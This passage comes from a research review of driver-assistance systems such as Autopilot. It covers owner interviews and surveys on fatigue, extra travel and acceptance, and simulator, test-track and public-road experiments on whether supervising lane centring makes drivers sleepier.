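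The most careful of the interview studies is Hardman's *Travel Behavior Changes Among Users of Partially Automated Vehicles* (2020). He interviewed 36 Autopilot users in northern California, looking for a range of ages and households and adding women when he had too few. He didn't mention Autopilot until late in the interviews, to see whether people would bring it up themselves. Half named it as a benefit of owning the car, though only two had bought the car for it. When he asked them to describe using it, ten said they felt less stress and nine said they were less tired, mostly on long trips and in stop-and-go traffic. One man said that after 12 hours of driving he had enough energy to "go paint the town red".

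A quarter of this group mentioned tiredness, compared with 73 of 103 who mentioned workload to Nordhoff and colleagues. The two themes are not identical, but part of the gap may be because this group of owners was less devoted. Some of the relief may also come from the car itself rather than Autopilot. Nineteen of Hardman's interviewees praised the Tesla's smooth, quiet ride, while 18 named Autopilot as a benefit, and a quiet car is less tiring whether or not Autopilot is steering.

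All these accounts come from Tesla owners. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2023), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed a wider group for IIHS in 2021, with 200 users of Super Cruise and 202 each of ProPILOT Assist and Autopilot. They asked about habits, safety and attitudes but not tiredness. It is reasonable to expect that other systems that steer reliably on a motorway also spare their drivers effort, but there is little data on this.

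### More miles, some of them tired

If driving becomes less tiring, people may do more of it. Seventeen of Hardman's 36 interviewees, including three who were unsure, thought they travelled more in their Tesla than in their previous car, and none thought they travelled less. Thirteen of the 17 gave Autopilot as a reason, always alongside others such as low running costs and, for some, free charging. Ten of the 13 said they would travel less without Autopilot. Nine of the 36 had replaced some flights with drives, often to cities such as Portland or Los Angeles.

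*A Quantitative Investigation into the Impact of Partially Automated Vehicles* (Hardman, Chakraborty and Kohn, 2021) reports a November 2019 survey of a larger group of Californians who owned plug-in cars. The survey asked whether automation had changed their travel, with five answers from "far less" to "far more". Among 628 Autopilot users, 36% reported more long-distance travel, compared with 21% of 312 people with other systems that steer and control speed, and 15% of 340 who used only adaptive cruise control. Few people reported more local travel, including at most 10% of Autopilot users. Reports of extra travel were more common among people whose systems take over more of the driving, which makes sense if comfort is the cause.

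The researchers also estimated that Autopilot users drove 4,884 more miles a year than similar people who did not have it, matching the two groups on income, age, attitudes and other recorded facts. For someone who would otherwise drive 10,000 miles a year, that much extra driving would cancel out a cut of about a third in crashes per mile.

The estimate is probably too high. If the 36% of survey respondents who reported more long-distance driving accounted for all the added miles, they would have driven an average of about 13,600 extra miles each a year, which is more than many people drive altogether. Matching can only balance what the researchers recorded, and people who already planned to drive a lot had a good reason to pay for Autopilot. Some miles may also have shifted from another car in the household. Still, a much smaller increase could cancel a modest safety gain, especially if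 people drove the extra miles late at night and tired.

Some owners report relying on Autopilot when they are tired. One driver interviewed by Nordhoff and colleagues said the system let them lean back when tired and take "a mental break for a few minutes" while the car handled the motorway. Another feared microsleeps on late drives, felt "significantly safer" with the system as a backup, and had relied on it this way two weeks before the interview. A third found it handy after "a few too many drinks". Of the 103 drivers interviewed, 22 described relying on Autopilot too much, and 15 described letting their minds wander or driving while fatigued, in some cases falling asleep.

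Three of Hardman's interviewees had slept with Autopilot on. One nodded off and woke to find that "the car was still driving fine". He said driving had become so much less tiring that he sometimes drove where he might once have flown. Another estimated he had dozed for five or ten minutes at a time when he was "just dead tired", and he attributed 30% to 40% of his extra travel to Autopilot. For these two, the system seems to have added miles and made it easier to drive them while sleepy. Two people cannot show how common this is, but they do show that some tired drivers rely on lane centring.

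The IIHS survey is weak evidence of how many owners sleep while using driver assistance. Ten per cent of Autopilot users told Mueller and colleagues that they at least sometimes slept while driving with the system on, compared with 3% for each of the other two systems. But 6% of the Autopilot users also said they at least sometimes slept while driving *without* it, which is hard to believe because people who did so would be unlikely to survive for long. Careless clicking is a likelier explanation, since two-thirds of the Tesla owners answered online, whereas nine in ten Super Cruise owners answered by phone. The researchers threw out 38 responses for poor quality and may have missed others. The figures for sleeping with the system on and off did not differ significantly for any brand, so they do not show that automation made sleeping more common.

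### What drivers can tell about themselves

Drivers know how much effort a trip took, and there is little reason to doubt owners who say it took less with driver assistance. They are much worse at judging how close they are to falling asleep. Automotive Fleet's *75% of Drivers Don’t Recognize When They are Very Drowsy* describes an AAA Foundation study that tested this in a driving simulator at the University of Iowa. Volunteers arrived at 11 p.m. or 2:30 a.m. after a day without naps or caffeine, and drove 150 miles on a simulated motorway. They rated their drowsiness at four points, and the researchers used video to measure how much of a minute their eyelids were closed.

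Of the drivers who rated themselves only slightly drowsy, 75% were moderately or very drowsy. The headline reverses this result. When drivers were very drowsy, with their eyes closed for more than a quarter of the minute, they gave a low rating 25% of the time. Very drowsy drivers therefore usually noticed something, but a driver who feels fairly alert late at night may well be drowsy. The 75% is partly due to the study's design, since almost anyone is sleepy at 2:30 a.m., and it would be lower among people driving after breakfast.

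Noticing their drowsiness did not help the volunteers much either. They could take a break about every 20 minutes, but nearly half never did. Even when they rated themselves extremely drowsy, they kept driving more than three-quarters of the time. Simulator crashes are harmless, and volunteers may have wanted to finish the session, so people on a real road may be more careful. But drivers who trust Autopilot to cover for a microsleep are also choosing to drive while drowsy, and the system gives them a better excuse to do so.

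Partial automation may make it harder for drivers to judge how tired they are, because it removes some of the strain they judge by. Only measurements of eyes and brain activity can show whether drivers feel fresher while growing sleepier. Interviews also cannot establish how well people watch the road. Forty-seven of the drivers Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed said that Autopilot let them notice more of their surroundings, and 46 described increasingly failing to watch the road. Both could be true, even of one person on different stretches of the same road.

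Crash risk is even harder for owners to judge from experience. Thirteen of Hardman's 36 interviewees thought Autopilot made them safer, and some described the car braking before they did. Nordhoff's drivers had used Autopilot for 27 months on average. At 10,000 miles a year and the average crash rate in Goodall's data, which includes minor bumps, a driver could expect about 0.45 crashes in that time. Raising or lowering the rate by 20% would change this by 0.09 crashes. No individual could notice that, and most owners who had no crashes in two years with the system would also have had none without it. Owners do notice near misses, but they can't know which ones they would have handled themselves.

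### How much safer a self-driving car has to be

Owners have already accepted the systems they use, so the wider public's views are a separate matter. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) tried to estimate an acceptable level of risk without asking people to name a number. They surveyed 499 people, asking different groups whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk from human drivers or self-driving cars. For each kind of vehicle, they fitted a curve relating the share of people who accepted a risk to the logarithm of its frequency. They used the curves to estimate how rare crashes by self-driving cars had to be for people to accept them as readily as crashes by human drivers.

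In the Chinese survey, people would tolerate the risk of self-driving cars only if the cars were four or five times as safe as human drivers. Half of the respondents would broadly accept the risk only if it were about a hundred times lower than the current risk of traffic, a standard that few activities, and certainly not driving, would meet.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies, with 4,566 participants in total, of why people ask for so much safety. The researchers found two main reasons. One is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a machine's decision more than the same decision by a person. The other is the better-than-average effect, meaning that most people rate themselves as better drivers than most others, and so see no gain in a car that is only as safe as the average driver. The researchers found both attitudes hard to shift,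 and suggested that advocates of self-driving cars may be wrong to rely so heavily on safety to sell them.

For someone who crashes half as often as average, or thinks they do, a car must be twice as safe as average just to match their own driving. In Goodall's data, sober, rested and attentive driving had about two-thirds of the average crash rate, so a car would need to be 1.5 times as safe as average to match it. People wanted a car four to five times as safe, about three times what a careful driver needs to break even. Even people who think they crash half as often as average would be asking for a car at least twice as safe as they believe themselves to be. Confidence in one's own driving therefore explains only part of the demand, and distrust of machines, or a wish to be compensated for giving up control, must explain the rest.

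Drivers who believe they are safer than average are not always wrong, because a small number of very dangerous drivers can pull up the average crash rate. Suppose one driver in ten crashes ten times as often as each of the others. The other nine would be right to think they crash about half as often as average. They would be wrong only if most of them also claimed to be safer than the median driver.

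Demands like these in practice amount to requiring perfection, since a system that must be a hundred times safer won't be released soon. But they are poor evidence about partial automation. Both surveys were about cars that drive themselves, and people who supervise a system may feel that the ordinary risk of driving still applies. Respondents also give up nothing by demanding more safety in a survey. Mueller and colleagues describe the evidence on whether partial automation improves safety at all as mixed, but their respondents had bought it and used it regularly. This suggests that people will accept convenience without proof of extra safety, provided that they feel in charge.

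### Trust in assistance has grown while trust in driverless cars has fallen

The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* is the best record of how opinion has moved. Each summer the foundation surveys about 2,000 people chosen to represent the American population. They watch a video explaining the levels of automation, and the analysis includes only licensed drivers who say they understand at least some of it. When asked which level they would be most comfortable with in their own car if cost were no barrier, between 20% and 26% chose Level 2, depending on the year, and the share rose over the period. Trust in Level 2 to avoid a crash also rose, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell.

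The foundation also looked at 316 drivers who answered in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. More than half of those who first chose Level 4 or 5 later chose something lower, and nearly half of those who had wanted no automation moved up. Some of this movement would happen anyway, because a person who starts at the top of a scale can only move down. But the group's totals also shifted. Based on the foundation's figures, the share preferring Level 2 grew from 24% to about 32%, and the share preferring Level 4 or 5 fell from 34% to about 25%. The 316 drivers are not nationally representative, though their preferences moved in the same direction as those in the full survey.

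Malfunction was the most common worry at every level. In 2025, 47.2% of drivers were very or extremely concerned that Level 2 technology might malfunction, compared with 80.6% for Level 5. Worries about Level 2 fell on every point the survey covered, including cost, hacking and distraction. The foundation suggests that news of driverless taxis passing stopped school buses or driving through police operations may have hurt opinion of the higher levels. It also admits that its definitions are nearly a decade old and may not match how people think about the cars they can now buy or ride in.

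These attitudes do not match the safety evidence very well. Driverless taxis have the better record so far, at least by Waymo's count, but drivers trust them less each year. Drivers have come to trust partial automation more, though its safety benefit is unsettled. Familiarity is the obvious explanation, because most newer cars now come with lane centring and adaptive cruise control and hardly anyone has a driverless car. Control probably matters as well, since only 32.6% worried about lacking it at Level 2. But drivers can feel in control of a car without being ready to take over from it. In the IIHS survey, 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road, as did 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users.

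The public seems to see this danger. In the AAA survey, 44% worried that drivers would rely too much on Level 2, almost as many as feared a malfunction. Specialists ranked the danger higher. *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports a 2026 survey in which 30% of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems. Two-thirds thought that advertising exaggerated what the systems could do. The brake maker Brembo paid for the survey. It also found that 88% of 5,000 road users support tougher safety measures, but that finding concerned road safety in general and is weak evidence of attitudes to driver assistance.

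Users mostly welcome being checked. Across the three brands in the IIHS survey, 56% or 57% called attention reminders extremely helpful for getting drivers to watch the road, and about half felt extremely safe knowing that the car would issue them. Around a fifth of those who had received a reminder found it at least somewhat annoying. Support was weaker for lockouts, which stop an inattentive driver from using the system for a while. Of all Autopilot users, 43% thought lockouts extremely helpful, compared with 32% of those who had experienced one.

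## Sleepiness in simulators and on test tracks

Owners say that partial automation leaves them less tired, but people are poor judges of how close they are to falling asleep. Researchers can test this by having the same person drive by hand and supervise the automation on the same road, while recording their eyes, brain activity and reactions. In most of these experiments, supervising made people sleepier, but the effect on their reactions is less consistent.

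### How researchers measure sleepiness

The simplest way to measure sleepiness is to ask people to rate it. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale covers the past ten minutes and runs from 1 (very alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). *Tracking Vigilance While Driving* counts a score of 7 or more as sleepy. The ratings generally agree with brain recordings, according to *Evaluating Electroencephalogram-Based Predictive Model for Drowsiness Measurement to Reduce Accident Risk*, but they may be a poor guide to crashes. In a simulator study of sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing at night, *Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents* found that measured drowsiness was associated with crashes but the drivers' own ratings were not. Expectations can also influence ratings, because volunteers always know whether they have been driving or watching.

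Eye movements are harder to influence. An alert driver's eyes jump from point to point, but they start to roll slowly from side to side as the driver drifts towards sleep. Electrodes beside the eyes can detect this, and cameras can measure how much of the time the eyelids cover the pupils.

Researchers often measure attention with the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person spends several minutes pressing a button as soon as each signal appears. Responses slower than half a second count as lapses.

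Electrodes on the scalp record brain rhythms of different frequencies. The alpha rhythm, at 8 to 12 cycles a second, tends to strengthen with fatigue. The slower theta rhythm is harder to interpret. One German team found it stronger when people drove manually than when they rode in a Level 3 car, and concluded that the automation left them with too little to do. Another German team found it stronger under partial automation and concluded that the automation tired drivers. Either interpretation might be right in its own setting, but theta is weak evidence against automation if both higher and lower readings are taken as signs of a problem.

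### The NASA Ames experiments

In the most thorough comparison, *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021) at NASA's Ames Research Center in California tested 59 people in three experiments. The first had 19 participants, and a repeat of it had 20 others. In the third, another 20 people listened to music they had chosen. Wrist monitors worn by all participants for two weeks beforehand showed that they slept about six hours a night on average.

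Each person came to the laboratory once, in the daytime, and made two drives of about 48 minutes in random order. The simulator was a 32-inch television with a steering wheel and pedals, and it showed a flat, monotonous rural road with light traffic. In one drive, people steered, accelerated and braked. In the other, the car did this while they kept both hands on the wheel and watched the road. In both drives, they pressed a button whenever they saw a road sign on the right, a task meant to keep them involved. Occasionally a pedestrian crossed or a vehicle braked ahead, but the automated car always handled these events without the driver's help.

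After each drive, people rated their sleepiness and took a five-minute reaction test. In each table cell, the first figure is the average for driving by hand and the second is the average for supervising.

| Measure | First experiment | Repeat | With music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rolling eye movements per drive | 5.0 / 14.5 | 0.8 / 6.9 | 0.8 / 5.8 |
| Karolinska rating after the drive | 5.4 / 6.9 | 5.5 / 6.6 | 4.7 / 5.9 |
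| Lapses in the reaction test | 1.0 / 2.3 | 0.6 / 1.7 | 0.8 / 0.5 |
| Average reaction time (milliseconds) | 302 / 318 | 273 / 294 | 263 / 265 |

The eye movements are the strongest result. They were three to eight times as frequent during supervision, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance in any of the three groups. The person who counted them did not know which drive a recording came from. Individuals differed widely, however. In the first experiment, the standard deviation for supervised drives was almost as large as the average, so some people hardly dozed and others dozed repeatedly.

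The sleepiness ratings rose by one to one and a half points in three separate groups. Each rise only just reached statistical significance, but the three together are more convincing than any one alone.

The reaction test is weaker evidence. Because of lost data, only nine of the 19 people in the first experiment had usable results, and the slowing in their average reaction time could have been chance. In the repeat, people were about 22 milliseconds slower after supervising. Flynn-Evans and colleagues point out that a blood alcohol level of 0.5 grams per litre, the legal limit in much of Europe, slows reactions by 15 milliseconds. But alcohol impairs far more than the speed of pressing a button, and at 70 mph a car travels only about half a metre in 15 milliseconds. People also had about one more lapse in five minutes after supervising than after driving by hand, roughly twice as many. These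 extra lapses matter more than the slowing, because a driver who misses a signal for a while may travel much further than half a metre.

The difference in lapses and reaction times disappeared with music. People still had about seven times as many slow eye movements when supervising and still felt sleepier afterwards, so Flynn-Evans and colleagues concluded that music was not a suitable remedy. But it is not clear that music had any effect, because nobody drove both with and without it. The music group also included no one who slept less than five hours a night, while the other groups included a few. The music group's eye movements were similar to those of the group in the repeat.

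Flynn-Evans and colleagues think that supervising mostly reveals sleepiness rather than creating it. People arrive short of sleep, steering keeps them alert, and the sleepiness shows once they stop steering. If so, those who sleep least should doze most while supervising. This was true in the repeat experiment. The first experiment showed a similar pattern that was not statistically significant, and the music experiment showed no link. The explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, a well-rested driver loses little by using the system, but if the boredom itself makes people sleepy, rest will not protect them.

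The brain recordings add little. The strength of the rhythms did not differ consistently between the drives. Activity at four points along the scalp did rise and fall together less during supervision, but the researchers connect this kind of coordination with controlling movement, so it may have been lower partly because the supervising drivers were not steering.

### How much of the driving the person keeps

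In the NASA simulator, the automation did everything, and nothing depended on the person watching. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers from Ulm University and Bosch, compared different degrees of responsibility in a real car. On a test track in Stuttgart, 23 people with no experience of automated cars each made three 17-minute rides in a converted Volkswagen Golf, lapping a two-kilometre loop at up to 50 km/h. They drove the car themselves on one ride. On the Level 2 ride, the researchers told them to supervise constantly and step in if the system failed. On the Level 3 ride, the researchers told them the car would alert them in advance if they had to take over.

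People rated themselves 0.8 points sleepier on the Karolinska scale after the Level 3 ride than after driving by hand, and their alpha rhythm was stronger. The Level 2 ride did not differ significantly from manual driving on any measure of sleepiness. According to the paper's abstract, Level 3 also made people sleepier than Level 2, but only the comparison with manual driving was statistically significant. The experiment detected a difference of 0.8 points, so it would probably have detected one as large as NASA's if Level 2 had produced it. Knowing that they had to catch the system's mistakes may have kept people awake during the Level 2 ride, at least for 17 minutes.

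Participants also rated their workload about the same in Level 2 as in manual driving, and lower in Level 3. This does not contradict owners who find motorway trips less tiring with the system, because driving around a test track for a quarter of an hour is not long enough to tire people, and the participants had not used the system before.

The same team also tested whether drivers notice less of their surroundings when using automation. In *From Driver to Supervisor*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) played unexpected sounds to 30 people on a track and recorded the brain's response, which peaks about 0.3 seconds after each sound. The response was weaker in both Level 2 and Level 3 than in manual driving. Drivers using automation may have been withdrawing attention from their surroundings, or monitoring the car may have taken up their spare attention. The researchers could not tell which,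 and they note that an earlier simulator experiment found stronger responses under automation.

*Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017) reports that 20 people in a Swedish simulator had weaker brain responses to tones under partial automation, even though each drive lasted only five or six minutes. The participants also found the automated drives less demanding. Five minutes is too short for much fatigue to build up, so part of the loss of attention seems to come directly from having less to do.

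A team led by Thomas Kundinger, of the carmaker Audi, studied sleepiness over a longer period on a test track. Flynn-Evans and colleagues report that the team found people became sleepier over a 45-minute drive with Level 2 automation. People driving by hand also become sleepier with time, so this finding does not by itself count against the system. But *Driver drowsiness in automated and manual driving* (Kundinger, Riener and Sofra, 2020) compared the two kinds of driving, and the Ulm researchers cite that comparison as evidence that automation makes drivers drowsier.

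Professional drivers also become sleepier with automation. In another Swedish simulator, 24 lorry drivers each made three 45-minute drives. On one, they used ordinary cruise control. On another, the lorry automatically followed ten metres behind the one in front (platooning) while the driver steered. On the remaining drive, the system steered too. When the system both followed and steered, drivers rated themselves 1.4 points sleepier on the Karolinska scale than with cruise control. Having to steer delayed the sleepiness but did not prevent it. Although drivers were sleepier when platooning, they thought they had a better grasp of the traffic.

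This experiment's baseline is realistic, because many drivers who turn off lane centring will still use cruise control. But the platooning drivers spent 45 minutes looking at the back of a lorry, which could itself have made them drowsy, while those on cruise control had an open road.

### Do sleepier drivers react more slowly?

Sleepiness matters for safety mainly if it stops people from responding in time. The experiment by Saxby and colleagues, in which a parked van pulled out in front of people who had just been watching an automated car, remains the clearest evidence that it does. Those drivers braked later and took an average of 1.02 seconds to begin steering away, compared with 0.65 seconds for people who had been steering against the wind. The braking and steering averages leave out people who did not brake (11 of 168) or did not steer (22 of 168).

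Saxby and colleagues also found that people who had been watching the automation reported trying as hard to focus on the task as those who had driven normally, so telling drivers to pay attention may not help much. Letting drivers choose when to use the automation does not seem to solve the problem either. Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*, let people switch on full automation themselves and still found more fatigue and distress afterwards.

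The best recent experiment, reported in *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025), had more mixed results. In Oldenburg, Germany, 28 people each made two simulated night drives of an hour each. In one they steered against gusts of wind, and in the other they supervised a car that steered itself. Every few seconds they passed a parked car and had to press a button if it stuck out into the lane.

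People showed more physical signs of fatigue under partial automation than when they drove by hand. Their eyes were closed for more of the time and their alpha rhythm was stronger. Both signs increased over the hour in both conditions. But people did not feel significantly sleepier after supervising, rating their sleepiness 4.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 after driving by hand and 2.6 at the start. They also found supervising less work.

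Drivers missed no more hazards under automation than in manual driving, classifying about 99% of the parked cars correctly in both drives. Under automation, their reactions were a little faster for the first 20 minutes, then slowed to about the same speed as in manual driving. When steering by hand, they drifted further from the middle of the lane over the hour, a problem that lane centring removes. Their average error rose from 0.53 metres in the first ten minutes to 0.62 in the last ten.

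Scanlon and colleagues based their parked-car task on earlier experiments by Greenlee and colleagues, in which people did get worse over time, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Over 40 minutes, drivers in both conditions detected fewer hazards, but only those supervising the automation lost some of their ability to tell a dangerous car from a safe one. The two teams' results may differ because the tasks differed in difficulty. In Oldenburg, a badly parked car appeared roughly every 35 to 40 seconds, often enough to keep people looking, and nearly everyone spotted nearly all of them. A real supervisor may wait hours for the one event that matters, so equal scores on this task are limited reassurance.

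Automation that demands less of the driver appears to bring fatigue on sooner. *Asleep at the automated wheel* (2019) describes a simulator experiment in which 60 people drove for up to an hour, either by hand or with a highly automated car. According to a summary in *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (Zhou, Alsaid and colleagues, 2021), drivers with automation showed facial signs of fatigue 5 to 25 minutes earlier than sleep-deprived people driving by hand. Those with automation also did worse when they had to take over.

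### What the designs leave out

People are probably sleepier in a simulator than on a real road, whether they steer or supervise, because they don't fear a crash. The lack of danger may matter more when they supervise, because steering badly has visible consequences even on a screen. Experiments on public roads have found smaller effects or none.

The NASA volunteers also could not eat, drink, chew gum or talk to stay alert, and had to keep their hands at ten and two on the wheel. Kundinger, Sofra and Riener (2020), in *Assessment of the Potential of Wrist-Worn Wearable Sensors for Driver Drowsiness Detection*, applied similar rules to 30 people in a simulator and also banned the radio. They wanted drowsy drivers because they were testing a wristband that detects drowsiness. They avoided handing control back to the driver because that might have kept people awake, and they expected the instruction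 to watch the road to make people drowsy faster. This is a sensible way to test a detector, but it cannot show how drowsy people get on an ordinary trip.

Some researchers state this limit explicitly. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), volunteers watched a Level 3 simulation for 20 minutes with no other task. The researchers call this a setting for passive fatigue, but do not assume that every volunteer was in the same state. They add that leaving out other tasks limits how far their results apply. In real cars, drivers may use the spare attention to talk to a passenger, which could help, or to read their phones, which would keep them awake but take their eyes off the road.

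The manual drives were not always a fair comparison. The Oldenburg gusts came every 12 to 15 seconds and could push the car more than a metre sideways, so drivers had to steer much more actively than on a calm motorway. Active steering keeps people alert, which makes automation look worse. The NASA experiments had no wind, and people still showed far fewer signs of sleep when driving by hand than when supervising the automation.

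The most serious limitation for anyone weighing up the benefits is that the drives were short. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2025), which used 50-minute rides on a test track, reports that related experiments lasted about 25 minutes. The drawbacks of supervision can appear on drives of these lengths. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments that found signs of fatigue after 15 or 20 minutes of automated driving, and *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* reports that reactions to a side task began to decline after about 40. But the drives were too short to test the benefit that owners describe, of arriving fresher after many hours. Saxby and colleagues warn that active fatigue may become more dangerous on longer drives than their results suggest. A driver who has been steering for six hours could be in a worse state than one who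 has been supervising for as long, and none of these experiments would have detected it.

The people on the Stuttgart track had never used an automated car, and novelty probably kept them alert. Regular users may relax more and become sleepier, but they may also have learned when the system needs watching.

The evidence for physical signs of sleepiness withstands most of these doubts. On a monotonous simulated road, people who supervise the automation for 45 minutes to an hour show more signs of drifting towards sleep than when they drive by hand. Three NASA groups showed this effect, as did the participants in Oldenburg, with different measures of the eyes. The evidence that supervising also slows reactions is weaker, since the effect varies with the task and disappeared in the music experiment. On test tracks, drivers who supervised a real Level 2 car and knew they were responsible showed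 no significant increase in sleepiness over a short ride.

Drivers can doze more without crashing more, because a car that holds its lane may stay safe while the driver is unresponsive. Suppose, for illustration, that each slow eye movement in the first NASA experiment marks three seconds in which the driver would miss anything. People would then have been unresponsive for about 1.5% of the supervised drive and 0.5% of the manual one. If the system made a dangerous error every 1,000 miles, drivers would sleep through one about every 66,000 miles. The average driver already crashes about once per 50,000 miles, including minor bumps, so dozing would add almost as many crashes again. If the system made such an error only every 10,000 miles, dozing would add less than a tenth of the average driver's current number of crashes, and lane centring might well prevent more crashes than that.

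## Sleepiness and attention in experiments on public roads

Teams in Sweden and Utah have compared manual driving with supervising a driver-assistance system in real traffic, with a researcher in the car. They found much smaller differences than most simulator studies had, and researchers disagree about what the remaining differences mean.

### Swedish drives by day and by night

Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness*, tested 89 drivers on a Swedish motorway. They compared manual driving with partial automation, and rested drivers by day with sleep-deprived drivers by night. Lu, Karlsson and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Driver Sleepiness Using Consumer Wearable Devices*, analysed heart-rate data from 43 of the same drivers and described the procedure in detail.

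Each participant drove on two days, one day manually and the other with partial automation. On each day they drove 180 km along the E4 and back, starting at 3 or 5 in the afternoon, and repeated the route at 1 or 3 in the morning. The researchers had asked them to sleep at least seven hours on each of the three nights before. The cars were two Volvos with a second set of controls for a test leader, who spoke only to ask for a rating on the Karolinska sleepiness scale every five minutes. The team needed the Swedish government's permission to let sleepy people drive on a public road, and cancelled four drives because the driver was a hazard.

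Driving at night made people markedly sleepier. They rated themselves sleepier, their blinks lasted longer, their eyes were closed more of the time, and their hearts beat more slowly. Partial automation slightly shifted several of these measures in the same direction. It also strengthened the alpha and theta rhythms in the brain. In the daytime, when people were alert, automation had little or no effect on sleepiness.

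In Lu and colleagues' data, severe sleepiness depended far more on the time of day than on whether partial automation was on. They divided the 43 people's drives into 3,230 five-minute periods, of which 545 had a sleepiness rating of 8 or 9, meaning that the driver was struggling to stay awake. Of these 545 periods, 526 came during the night drives. Manual driving accounted for 265 and partial automation for 280. Moving the trip to the afternoon would therefore have avoided nearly all the severe sleepiness, whereas turning off the automation would have avoided about a twentieth of what occurred with it on.

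These counts may understate the effect of automation. Lu and colleagues kept only people with usable data from all four drives, which excluded anyone whose drive the team had cancelled. They also note that drivers sometimes rated their sleepiness as low while showing obvious signs of it. Part of the effect of night comes from distance, since everyone had already driven the route once that day.

The result fits the NASA researchers' explanation for their simulator results, that supervising automation mainly reveals sleepiness a person already has. The NASA volunteers, who slept about six hours a night, dozed in the daytime. The Swedish volunteers were told to sleep at least seven, and by day they stayed almost as alert with automation as without it.

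Ahlström and colleagues leave open whether lane and distance keeping make up for the extra sleepiness. In an interview for *The eego™ sports project showcase*, published by ANT Neuro, which made the brain-recording equipment, Ahlström says the effect on fatigue crashes is hard to predict because more passive fatigue would cause some crashes and the assistance would prevent others. Lu and colleagues' counts allow a rough estimate. If automation raises the number of very sleepy periods from 265 to 280, it has to prevent a little over 5% of the crashes that would happen in such periods to break even. Lane centring might well do that. The estimate leaves out crashes that the system itself causes when a sleepy driver fails to correct it.

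It also assumes that people would make the same night drives with or without the system, and this assumption matters more. An average night drive in Lu and colleagues' group included about six very sleepy five-minute periods, and using automation added roughly a third of a period. If having the system led people to make one extra night drive for every 17 they would have made anyway, the extra drive would add as much severe sleepiness as automation added to the other 17.

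### Heart rate and reactions on Utah motorways

In the pilot study *Driver arousal and workload under partial vehicle automation* (2020), Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, psychologists at the University of Utah, tested 28 rested drivers who had never used partial automation. Participants drove a 44-mile stretch of Interstate 80 with and without it. The researchers compared five measures of workload and of arousal, meaning how alert and activated the body is, and none differed significantly between the two conditions.

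For the larger main experiment, reported in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021) recruited 71 people aged 21 to 64, again new to partial automation. The participants drove a Cadillac, a Nissan, a Tesla and a Volvo, though not everyone drove all four, and each drive lasted about 20 minutes. The researchers recorded heart rate, which drops as people become drowsy, and the variation between one heartbeat and the next, which shrinks as mental effort rises. A small motor taped to the driver's arm buzzed every three to five seconds, and the driver responded by pressing a button against the steering wheel. A slow response usually means that driving is taking up more of the person's attention.

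Heart rate rose by about one beat a minute or less during the drives, whether people were steering or supervising. Beat-to-beat variation did not differ significantly between the two. On average across the cars and age groups, people responded to the buzz in about 479 milliseconds when driving by hand and 493 with automation. Supervising drivers were slower in seven of the eight combinations of car and age group, but the average gap of 14 milliseconds could have been due to chance.

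In a questionnaire, the drivers agreed that they could relax with the system on, but were close to neutral on whether it reduced the stress of driving. They disagreed that it made travelling boring.

The conditions favoured alertness. Everyone had slept at least six hours, the cars were unfamiliar, and a research assistant sat in the passenger seat. The buzzer may also have helped keep people awake. It went off about 270 times in 18 minutes of measurement, whereas someone supervising an ordinary trip might go an hour without needing to respond to anything.

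### How a Bayes factor can support "no difference"

Failing to find a significant difference does not show that there is none, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real one. Lohani and colleagues therefore also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how well two competing explanations predicted the data:

*Bayes factor = probability of the data if automation matters ÷ probability of the data if it does not*

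A Bayes factor above 1 favours a difference, and one below 1 favours no difference. In the pilot study, the factors for the five measures ran from 0.030 to 0.059, so the data were between 17 and 33 times as probable if automation made no difference. In the main experiment, the factors were 0.0002 for heart rate and reaction time and 0.0004 for heartbeat variation, so the data were thousands of times as probable on that assumption. On the researchers' scale, a factor below 0.01 is extreme evidence for no difference.

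How strong the evidence looks depends on how big a difference the rival explanation predicts. Suppose an experiment finds an average difference in reaction time of zero, with a standard error of 10 milliseconds. If the rival explanation predicts differences of around 100 milliseconds in either direction, the Bayes factor is 0.1, which is fairly strong evidence against it. If it predicts differences of around 10 milliseconds, the Bayes factor is 0.7, which is hardly any evidence against it.

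The Utah Bayes factors also depend on which models the researchers compared. One model left automation out. The other allowed automation to have a different effect on each age group in each of the four cars, which adds eight parameters. A Bayes factor penalises extra parameters that do little to improve the predictions, so 0.0002 is mainly evidence against that complex pattern of effects, and much weaker evidence against a single slowing of about 14 milliseconds in every car.

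A second analysis of the same drivers, *Driver's Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2020, for the AAA Foundation), did find small differences. Under automation, people responded to the buzz more slowly, missed it more often and had a weaker alpha rhythm. These differences were statistically significant but explained at most 2.7% of the variation in any measure. Drivers also said that using the system was more exciting and made them more nervous. Strayer and colleagues concluded that people paid slightly more attention to the road when supervising, and that the differences in arousal and workload were too small to matter. The two teams, which shared most of their members, agree that partial automation changes alertness very little for rested beginners on a 20-minute drive.

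### Weeks of practice on the daily commute

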